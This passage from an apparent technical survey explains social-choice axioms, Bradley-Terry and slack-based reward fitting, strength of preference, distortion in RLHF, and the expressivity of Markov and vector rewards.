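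Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using an example with only one annotator and three responses. Response *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0) and *c* has (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), so her rewards for *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and she ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*. The developers fit a linear reward to her three comparisons and require its weight vector to have length 1.

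| Comparison | Loss with her weights, scaled to length 1: (0.447, 0.894) | Loss with the best weights: (0.998, 0.055) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| *a* over *c* | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| *c* over *b* | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Her own weights rank all three pairs correctly, but the weights with the lowest loss put *c* below *b*. The features of *a* are far from those of the other two responses, so weight on the first feature greatly reduces the loss on both comparisons that involve *a*. The features of *b* and *c* are so close that no weight vector of length 1 can change the loss on that pair much. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget, most of which goes to long or common feature differences.

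Without the limit, developers could keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, and would eventually get her ranking right. When annotators disagree, however, the loss itself limits the weights, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair adds a large loss for each annotator who chose the other response.

The next table shows how this violates unanimity without an explicit limit. Two-thirds of the annotators rank responses by accuracy alone, and one-third by warmth alone. Developers fit a linear reward on these two features to everyone's comparisons of all six pairs.

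| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Friendly, improved | 21 | 71 | −0.018 |
| Neutral | 25 | 50 | 0.451 |
| Technical | 80 | 40 | 0.863 |

Every annotator prefers the improved friendly response to the original because it is more accurate and warmer, but the fitted reward ranks it lower. The weights are about 0.0035 per point of accuracy and −0.022 per point of warmth, so the reward penalises warmth, which no annotator dislikes.

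The other five pairs, on which the annotators disagree, determine the weights. The loss is lowest when the neutral response's reward is roughly half a point above the friendly one's, and the technical response's is a little under half a point above the neutral one's. Over these two steps, accuracy rises by 5 and then 55, while warmth falls by 20 and then 10, so a penalty on warmth fits the reward gaps better than a reward for accuracy does. The unanimous comparison has little influence because its responses differ by one point on each scale. To predict 95% agreement on that pair, the model would need two weights that add up to about 3, which would put the rewards of some disputed responses more than 30 points apart.

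This example also violates pairwise majority consistency. The majority ranks by accuracy, and a linear reward could have reproduced its ranking by putting all the weight on accuracy.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses three candidates that annotators disagree about and a near-copy of each. Nasipuri and colleagues noted in October 2026 that one weight vector in the proof is incorrect but can be corrected. One candidate, *c*, is at (0, 0) and its copy is at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues say that the weights (1, 1) rank the copy above *c*, as the majority does, but those weights give the copy a reward of $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, which is below *c*'s reward of zero. Weights of $(1, t)$ with $t$ greater than $1/\delta$ produce the majority's full ranking, so the theorem still holds.

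### Richer rewards and better-spread comparisons

Richer reward classes don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, for polynomial rewards up to any fixed degree, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency can both fail with only two features and three annotators. The proof places the responses so that only one polynomial in the class minimizes the loss, and that polynomial decreases in a direction every annotator likes. Adding a near-copy of one response, slightly further in that direction, creates the violation.

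They proved that unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and they conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers. These results show that violations can occur, but they don't show that violations are common. The proof also needs more responses for richer classes of reward functions. For polynomials of degree $d$, it needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for linear rewards and 112 for degree 10.

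Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Suppose the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward fitted to such data satisfies unanimity, as long as at least two annotators have different weight directions. This holds for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared.

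With data like this, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector and its angle to her own. At a fixed length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the learned reward contradicted a unanimous preference, some turn of its weight vector towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce its angle to every annotator's weight vector. That would lower everyone's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit. This argument fails in the example with accuracy and warmth because, in nearly all the comparisons, the more accurate response is less warm.

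Even when the directions are uniform, unanimity can still fail if differences are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can fix unequal lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. With hundreds of features, a realistic dataset could only approximate uniform coverage, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

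Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with uniform data, though it may not be desirable there. If two groups of annotators have different reward weights, it requires the learned reward to follow the first group when that group makes up 51% of annotators and switch entirely to the second when the first group's share falls to 49%. Many developers would prefer a compromise.

Unanimity is hard to reject as a requirement, but a large and varied group of annotators may agree unanimously on few pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply it mainly to systems in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In these systems, a violation means that a response gets a lower reward than another even though it is better by every principle.

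### A rule that satisfies both requirements

Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward to majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but that any method that uses only majority preferences and must return a linear reward's ranking can violate unanimity. In their proof, the majority preferences form an ordering that no linear reward can induce, so the method's ranking must reverse at least one majority preference. Whichever one it reverses, there is a population with the same majorities in which that preference is unanimous. The method can't detect the unanimity because its input doesn't include the size of each majority.

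Choosing the linear ranking that disagrees with the fewest annotators' judgements, added up over all pairs, doesn't guarantee unanimity either. So Ge and colleagues designed a rule that enforces it directly, which they call *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It works as follows:

1. Count how many alternatives each response beats by majority.
2. Keep only the linear rewards that agree with every unanimous preference.
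3. Among the responses that at least one of these rewards can rank first, give first place to the one with the most majority wins.
4. Fill second place in the same way, without changing first place, and continue down the ranking.

The rule ranks the four responses in the example as the majority does: technical, neutral, improved friendly, friendly. It satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if most annotators do, and keeps a winner first if an annotator moves it up her ranking. Checking whether a response can take a given place means solving a linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

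The rule can return a ranking only if at least one linear reward remains after the second step. If a linear reward induces an annotator's ranking, that reward remains, because the annotator shares every unanimous preference. This is why Ge and colleagues assume that annotators are reward-inducible in the linear class. One such annotator is enough for the rule to return a ranking, although some of its other guarantees need more.

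If no annotator is reward-inducible, the rule may return nothing. This happens when every annotator likes jokes only in short responses, because no linear reward on length and jokes can represent the preferences they share.

### Measuring the departure from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that annotators have linear rewards. They give each response $c$ a correction $\varepsilon_c$, which they call *slack*, so that its reward is $\langle\theta, \mathbf{x}_c\rangle + \varepsilon_c$. They then look for the smallest total slack that makes the reward satisfy a list of required preferences:

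$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon} \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle\theta, \mathbf{x}_a - \mathbf{x}_b\rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta \ \text{ for every required } a \succ b.$$

The margin $\eta$ rules out ties. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise developers could shrink the slack by making the weights larger. The problem is a single linear program, and it always has a solution because slack alone can produce any ranking.

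The required preferences are the unanimous ones and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. To break the cycles, Nasipuri and colleagues order the responses by how many majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that conflicts with this order. The order never conflicts with a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *y* loses to *x* and to every response that beats *x*, so *y* loses more contests than *x* and comes later.

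Slack exists only for responses in the data. A new response gets only the linear part of the reward, and the program is not designed to make that part accurate by itself. In one example, four responses have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The solution with the least slack gives this feature a negative weight, and its linear part reverses four of the annotator's six preferences, whereas a positive weight would reverse only two.

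They therefore add a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for each required preference that the linear part fails to satisfy by the full margin. In the example, a penalty of 30 makes the weight positive and raises the total slack from about 3.0 to 4.95.

For $m$ responses, $d$ features and $K$ required preferences, they prove that the total slack is at most

$$\min\Big\{\eta\Big\lfloor\frac{m^2}{4}\Big\rfloor + \lambda\eta K,\;\; \big(\eta + \Delta\sqrt{d}\big)\Big\lfloor\frac{m^2}{4}\Big\rfloor\Big\},$$

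where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a required preference. They also construct cases that need at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$.

With no penalty, the upper bound on total slack is $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, the amount needed to produce the ranking with every weight set to zero. For four responses, slacks of $1.5\eta$, $0.5\eta$, $-0.5\eta$ and $-1.5\eta$ do this, and their absolute values sum to $4\eta$. The bound therefore doesn't measure how close the annotators' preferences are to linear. A small total isn't enough to show that they are close, since developers can make it as small as they like by reducing the margin. Positive slack doesn't prove that a linear reward is impossible either, because the margin may be too large.

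It is more informative to compare the slack a dataset needs with the slack it would need without the linear part. In the Habermas Machine experiment, with 500 questions, four statements per question and a margin of 0.00001, slack alone would total about 0.02. The program used about 0.002, so the linear part made most of that slack unnecessary.

The error rates of 17.5% and 1.4% given earlier are the shares of required preferences that the linear part alone reversed. The next table breaks them down by type of preference.

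| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Nasipuri and colleagues describe the improvement as a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is the percentage-point difference between 17.51% and 1.39%. Relative to the Bradley-Terry fit, violations fell by 92%.

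The comparison favours the new method, which is designed to avoid reversing majority preferences, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is designed to match vote shares. Nasipuri and colleagues also stopped Bradley-Terry optimisation after at most 100 steps. Still, the table shows that a standard fit can contradict unanimous groups of real people.

The advantage was smaller with compressed features. The penalty method still reversed fewer preferences overall in all eight tests, but the Bradley-Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five of them. With 500 questions and 250 features, the Bradley-Terry fit reversed 6.3% of unanimous preferences and the penalty method reversed 8.0%. This is probably because the penalty treats a unanimous preference and a three-to-two majority alike, while the Bradley-Terry loss counts every vote.

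## Strength of preference, which rankings do not record

An annotator's ranking records which of two responses she prefers, but not by how much. Vote counts also omit this, since someone who barely cares counts as much as someone with a great deal at stake. The omission matters because training maximises average reward, which depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

### Two rewards with the same ordering

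Every strictly increasing transformation of a reward function, such as its cube, induces the same ordering. Rewards that carry no information beyond the ordering are *ordinal*. *Cardinal* rewards also carry information in the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the only changes that preserve their meaning are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant.

Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened. An annotator ranks the correct year first, the correct decade second and a wrong year last. Both of these reward functions induce her ordering:

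| Response | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct year | 10 | 10 |
| Correct decade | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong year | 0 | 0 |

The policy can give the correct decade, but when it names a year, it is right half the time. Naming a year therefore earns 5 on average under either reward. Under the first reward, giving the decade earns 8, so the policy learns to do that. Under the second, it learns to guess the year. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the annotator wants a cautious assistant or one that guesses.

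The ordering would be enough if the policy could always produce the best response and there were no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the penalty, the sizes of the reward differences matter even for a policy that knows the year. If the starting policy gives the three responses equally often and $\beta = 2.5$, the best policy under the first reward gives the correct year 68% of the time and the decade 31%. Under the second, it gives the correct year 94% of the time and the decade 4%.

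The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the reward gap between two responses from how consistently annotators choose one over the other. An annotator might pick the response without a typo 99% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 4.6. If a wrong dose is hard to spot, she might pick the response with the right dose only 75% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.1, even though she may think the dose matters far more than the typo.

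### Measuring rewards with gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the sizes a meaning that doesn't depend on mistakes. They considered a person's preferences over gambles, and assumed four axioms about any gambles $L$, $M$ and $N$:

1. **Completeness.** She can rank any two gambles, with ties allowed.
2. **Transitivity.** Her preferences over gambles are transitive, as in an ordering of responses.
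3. **Continuity.** If she prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, there is a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 at which getting $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise is exactly as good as $M$.
4. **Independence.** She prefers $L$ to $M$ exactly when she prefers "$L$ with probability $p$, otherwise $N$" to "$M$ with probability $p$, otherwise $N$", for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0.

If an annotator's preferences between gambles satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some reward function gives a higher expected reward to whichever gamble she prefers. Her preferences also determine the differences between rewards, up to a common positive scale factor.

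For the bridge question, let the correct year have reward 1 and the wrong year reward 0. The correct decade's reward is then the probability $p$ for which the annotator finds the decade exactly as good as a gamble that gives the correct year with probability $p$ and the wrong year otherwise. An annotator with the first reward in the table would name 80%, and one with the second would name 20%. By independence, this gamble can replace the decade wherever it appears in a larger gamble. Every gamble then reduces to an overall chance of the correct year, which equals the gamble's average reward, and the annotator prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

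Developers don't normally ask annotators about gambles. The axioms also give no reason to expect these numbers to match those the Bradley-Terry model infers from inconsistent choices.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. The reward $11s + h$ puts safety before helpfulness when it ranks responses, but not when it ranks gambles. A 5% chance of losing one point of safety lowers the average reward by 0.55, so one extra point of helpfulness outweighs it. If an annotator would refuse that risk however large the gain in helpfulness, no reward function's average can represent her preferences.

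Independence is the most disputed axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | \$1 million for certain | 10% chance of \$5 million, 89% of \$1 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of \$1 million | 10% chance of \$5 million |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In a version with smaller sums that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 82% took the certain amount in the first choice and 83% took the riskier option in the second. No reward function can produce both answers. The first requires

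$$0.11\,r(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,r(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,r(\$0),$$

and the second requires the opposite.

Leonard Savage defended the axiom by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, so he thought they should not affect the decision. Savage had given the common answers himself and changed the second one after working this out. Others reply that winning nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a certain million, so the two choices involve different outcomes. People redescribe outcomes in the same way to answer money-pump arguments, and the same limits are needed here. Lara Buchak defends the common answers directly in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), arguing that a reasonable person can care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, including how bad the worst one is.

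An annotator who agrees with Buchak may rank individual responses consistently. But she may value reducing the chance of a wrong dose from 1% to zero far more than reducing it from 11% to 10%, even though both reductions raise average reward by the same amount.

### Adding up different people's rewards

With a random policy, a single user faces a gamble. Across a million users, some get the right answer and others a wrong one, so the average reward combines the rewards of different people.

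The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't justify this sum, because they don't determine the scale of each person's rewards. Suppose one annotator's rewards for a formal and a casual reply are 1 and 0, and another's are 0 and 1. The two replies have the same average reward. If we multiply the second annotator's rewards by three, they describe her preferences over gambles equally well, but the casual reply now has the higher average. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which people often cite in support of averaging, leads to a weighted sum of individual rewards but doesn't determine the weights, for the same reason.

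In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) connect this to Arrow's theorem. They cite 1977 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, in which an average can serve as a collective ranking once people's rewards are comparable. They present measuring the intensity of preferences as the way out of Arrow's result. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measurement alone isn't enough, because the impossibility remains if each person's rewards are cardinal but can't be compared with other people's.

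Comparing strength of preference between annotators requires a further assumption. One option is to score everyone's worst response 0 and best response 1, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Another is to use the Bradley-Terry scale for everyone, which assumes that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. On that scale, a careful annotator who picks her favourite of two responses 95% of the time has a reward gap of 2.9 between them, while a hasty one who picks hers 73% of the time has a gap of 1. If they disagree, the careful annotator counts for about three times as much, even if they care equally.

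### Identical comparisons, opposite best responses

Even if rewards are comparable and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula on the same scale, pooled comparisons can hide which response is best on average. For example, a prompt asks for a quick noodle recipe. One response is short, and the other adds a warning that the sauce contains peanuts.

| Population | Share of annotators | Reward gap in favour of the short recipe | Chance of picking the short recipe |
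|---|---|---|---|
| No allergies | 100% | 0.2 | 55% |
| Some allergies | 90% | 0.45 | 61% |
| | 10% | −6 | 0.2% |

In both populations, 55% of choices favour the short recipe. Its average advantage is 0.2 in the first population and about −0.2 in the second, so the best response is the short recipe in the first and the recipe with the warning in the second. If each annotator makes one choice, even unlimited data can't distinguish the two populations.

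This happens because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps. An annotator with a gap of 6 already picks her favourite almost every time, so caring twice as much would hardly change her choices. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises with any nonlinear link between gaps and choices.

The error in estimating the average reward can also be arbitrarily large. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this holds for every method, even with only two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons. For example, if 75% of the pooled choices favour one response, both annotators may have a reward gap of 1.1 between the responses, or one may have a gap of 10 and the other almost none, which makes the average gap about 5.

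### How much average reward training can lose

*Distortion* measures this loss. For a given method, it is the average reward of the best available policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure for elections in 2006, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applied it to RLHF.

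They assume that each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that she prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(r(x)-r(y))\big)$, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply choices respond to rewards and is the same for all annotators. They study one prompt at a time with an unrestricted reward class and let the number of comparisons grow without limit.

If each annotator makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

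$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to $\kappa/2$ when choices are sharp. The proof builds a population in which every pair of responses splits the votes evenly. With $\kappa = 5$, suppose about 20% of annotators give one special response a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The rest give the special response 0 and everything else 0.1. The minority's near-certain votes balance the majority's hesitant ones, so the special response ties with all the others. Its average reward is 0.2, against 0.08 for the others, but no method can pick it out.

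Without a limit on drift, reward-based training puts all the policy's probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$. They also proved that, for sharp choices, it is at least about $\kappa$, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, attains the minimum exactly.

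| Sharpness $\kappa$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more reliable, because perfectly reliable annotators would always vote for their favourite, however little they cared. When annotators are less reliable, those who barely care choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel.

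The proof for Nash learning is short. The logistic curve lies between straight lines, so for any two policies, the first policy's win rate satisfies

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\big(\tfrac14 R(\pi) - \ell R(\pi')\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12}{\kappa},$$

where $R$ is average reward. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, including the best one. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average reward is at most $\tfrac14/\ell = D(\kappa)$ times the Nash policy's. The proof for Borda scores needs this kind of inequality twice, which is where the square comes from.

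When the policy must stay close to its starting point, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within that limit, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, and the following numbers fit their construction for $\kappa = 10$. One annotator in 5,000 gives *a*, *b* and *c* rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the rest give them 0.1, 0 and 1. Almost every comparison involves *c*, which *a* beats 0.022% of the time and *b* beats 0.025% of the time, so *b* gets a higher fitted reward than *a*. If the starting policy produces *a* and *b* equally often and never produces *c*, training can move it to *b*. Its average reward is then 0.0002, which is 500 times lower than the 0.1 it could have had by always producing *a*.

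This depends on annotators mostly judging a response that the policy can't produce. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such a mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to fixed limits. When the compared responses come from the starting policy, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, as the unavoidable minimum does. Otherwise, in what they call a representative regime, it is roughly $\kappa$ times a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. Developers who have annotators compare the starting policy's own responses can therefore expect to avoid the exponential loss.

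All these figures are worst cases, and they depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. In the example with the special response, adding 1 to every reward changes no one's choices, but it changes the ratio from 0.2/0.08 to 1.2/1.08, which lowers the distortion from 2.5 to about 1.1. The measure therefore requires a meaningful zero as well as a common scale.

### What richer questions recover

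The lower bound applies to every method when annotators' rewards can be almost anything and each annotator makes one comparison. Stronger assumptions or more informative questions can avoid it.

**Two comparisons per annotator.** In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards are linear in known features, that every annotator's weight vector has length 1, and that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. In their main model, annotators also answer without noise. One comparison per annotator is then enough to find the average reward. The directions in which an annotator says yes form a half-sphere centred on her weight vector, so their average points along it. If $Q(q)$ is the share of annotators who say yes to direction $q$, averaging over all directions gives

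$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big] = c\,\bar\theta,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average weight vector and $c$ is a known constant.

Strength of preference now shows up in trade-offs. An annotator with an allergy would give up a lot of brevity for a warning, and comparisons that trade one against the other reveal this. But if she cared three times as much about every feature, she would give the same answers. Assuming that all annotators' preference vectors have equal length means treating her as caring no more than anyone else.

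Single comparisons can't show how divided people are. If half the annotators love jokes and the other half hate them equally, every comparison splits evenly, and the same happens if they are divided over examples instead. Two comparisons per annotator distinguish these populations. When both pairs differ mainly in a joke, annotators in the first population pick the joke both times or neither time, while those in the second often switch. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons identify the whole distribution of weights, which lets developers penalise responses that please some people but displease others. Asking each annotator one graded question, whether they strongly prefer a response, also works for almost any threshold of "strongly", but everyone must use the same threshold, and developers must control the size of the difference between the responses as well as its direction.

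**Best-of-three choices.** *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards across the population follow a joint normal distribution, in which people who like one response may tend to like another. Pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations when all the average rewards are equal, because every pair then splits evenly whatever the correlations are. With three options and equal averages and spreads, unrelated responses get a third of the choices each, but near-copies split their votes, as "cat" and "feline" did. This splitting, which caused errors in the Bradley-Terry model, is what reveals the correlations here.

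Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, up to a common scale and a shift that affects every response equally. Their proof also assumes that, once that shift is removed, no response's reward is completely predictable from the others'. Comparisons between people again depend on an assumption, because multiplying one annotator's rewards by any positive number leaves her choices unchanged. Only the assumption of a normal distribution limits how developers may rescale different people's rewards.

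To model response times, Echenique and colleagues use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Noisy evidence for one response or the other builds up at an average rate $v$, equal to the reward gap, until it reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. The chance of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average time is $\tanh(bv)\,b/v$, so people with stronger preferences decide faster. In the noodle example, the annotators with allergies would take about a third as long as the others in their population, and this difference would distinguish their population from the one without allergies.

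Echenique and colleagues compute a number from each annotator's single choice and response time. The average of this number over many annotators equals their average reward gap, however their preferences vary. The method needs the boundary $b$, which they estimate from the response times, mainly the fastest ones. Their main proof assumes that reward gaps are bounded and that everyone has the same boundary. The shared boundary makes rewards comparable between people, but this assumption could easily fail, because a hasty annotator has a closer boundary and her quick answers look like strong preferences.

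In their tests on simulated data and on people's choices between sooner and later payments, the method did as well as one that knew the boundary in advance. A method that used only choices had a bias that more data did not remove. Neither test involved judging text. An annotator who compares two long answers spends much of her time reading, and developers would have to separate that time from the time she spends deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for such delays but note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

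## Reward for sequences of actions

An agent that books travel or controls a robot takes many actions in a row, and an annotator may have preferences about the whole sequence. A reward function could give each complete sequence one number, just as it gives one to each response. But standard reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each step and trains the agent to maximise the sum, which restricts the preferences a reward function can represent.

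At each step $t$ the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, a description of its current situation, and takes an action $a_t$. A policy now chooses an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and its total reward, or *return*, is

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later payments count for less. A reward is *Markov* if each payment depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

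How much this restricts preferences depends on what the state includes. When a language model writes a single response, the state contains the prompt and every word so far, so developers can assign the whole score at the last word. The restriction matters when the state leaves out part of the past. For example, a robot's state may include its position but not its route, and a long-running agent may have dropped its early steps from memory.

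### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, arguing that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and set up a company. They also argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that solving the general problem of maximising reward also solves special cases, whereas solutions to special cases rarely generalise.

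Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that agents should instead receive a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective. They argue that vector rewards are more general, because a single reward is a vector of length one. An agent with a vector reward can also learn about objectives that carry little weight now and adapt quickly if priorities change. When something goes wrong, people can see which trade-off the agent made. They find the pebble collector alarming because its reward depends only on pebbles. They concede that an agent with a single reward could develop several objectives of its own, as animals did through evolution, but they think it is easier to build these in.

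Another objection to weighted sums is that they can never favour some reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the extreme plans gets 5 or more, while the compromise gets 4. Someone who cares about the weaker of the two scores would choose the compromise. However, tossing a coin between the extreme plans gives an average of 5 for both speed and safety. The weighted sum therefore leaves out something valuable only if that person cares about the scores in each outcome, not just their averages.

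Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent lexicographic priorities. This is true of preferences over gambles, but the reward $11s + h$ did represent such priorities in a ranking of individual responses. An agent with a vector reward still has to choose, so developers must give it a rule for weighing the objectives.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

Whether rewards can express every task depends on what counts as a task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to specify one:

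- a set of acceptable policies, which must all do equally well and better than the rest
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a similar ranking of trajectories of a fixed length

They proved that each of these includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. Suppose an assistant orders lunch and then dinner for a client who wants fish at one meal and meat at the other, in either order. The state shows which meal the assistant is ordering, but not what it ordered earlier.

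| Lunch | Dinner | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Meat | Yes | $r(\text{lunch, fish}) + \gamma\, r(\text{dinner, meat})$ |
| Meat | Fish | Yes | $r(\text{lunch, meat}) + \gamma\, r(\text{dinner, fish})$ |
| Fish | Fish | No | $r(\text{lunch, fish}) + \gamma\, r(\text{dinner, fish})$ |
| Meat | Meat | No | $r(\text{lunch, meat}) + \gamma\, r(\text{dinner, meat})$ |

A reward can represent a preference for fish then meat over fish twice only if it is higher for meat than for fish at dinner. A preference for meat then fish over meat twice requires the opposite, so no reward can represent both.

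The annotator who liked jokes only in short responses posed the same problem. A Markov reward is a linear reward whose features count how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The earlier test for linear rewards therefore applies, and Abel and colleagues also use a linear program to check whether a suitable reward exists.

The program was tested on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Because the sets were random and not based on tasks people want done, these tests don't show how often real tasks have no suitable reward.

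Adding the lunch order to the state solves the client's problem, because the assistant can then receive a reward of 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch. Recording the full history would require a very large state space, since 30 meals with two options each have over a billion possible histories, but a short summary is usually enough. A *reward machine* assigns rewards based on a small memory that changes as events occur, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express this kind of task. Temporal logic, which states goals as formulas about what must happen eventually or always, can express it too, but it cannot express some rankings of policies that Markov rewards can.

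A vector reward also works without memory. One reward could count fish dishes and another meat dishes, and the client would accept any fixed plan for which both totals are positive. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of Markov rewards that characterises it. Policies that choose at random are harder to judge this way. An assistant that tosses a coin at each meal has positive average totals for both dishes, but it serves the same dish twice half the time.

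### The axiom behind step-by-step rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. It considers a person's preferences over gambles whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility it causes, so the rewards along a history add up to its utility, up to a constant. The reward hypothesis therefore needs no further axiom if the reward can depend on the whole history.

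For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. Each step must have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$, the person is indifferent between these two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

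In terms of utility, this means

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

A step may shrink the differences between its possible continuations, but it must shrink them all by the same factor and can't reverse any. Rearranging the equation shows that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ is the same for every $A$. Calling this quantity $r(t)$ gives $u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

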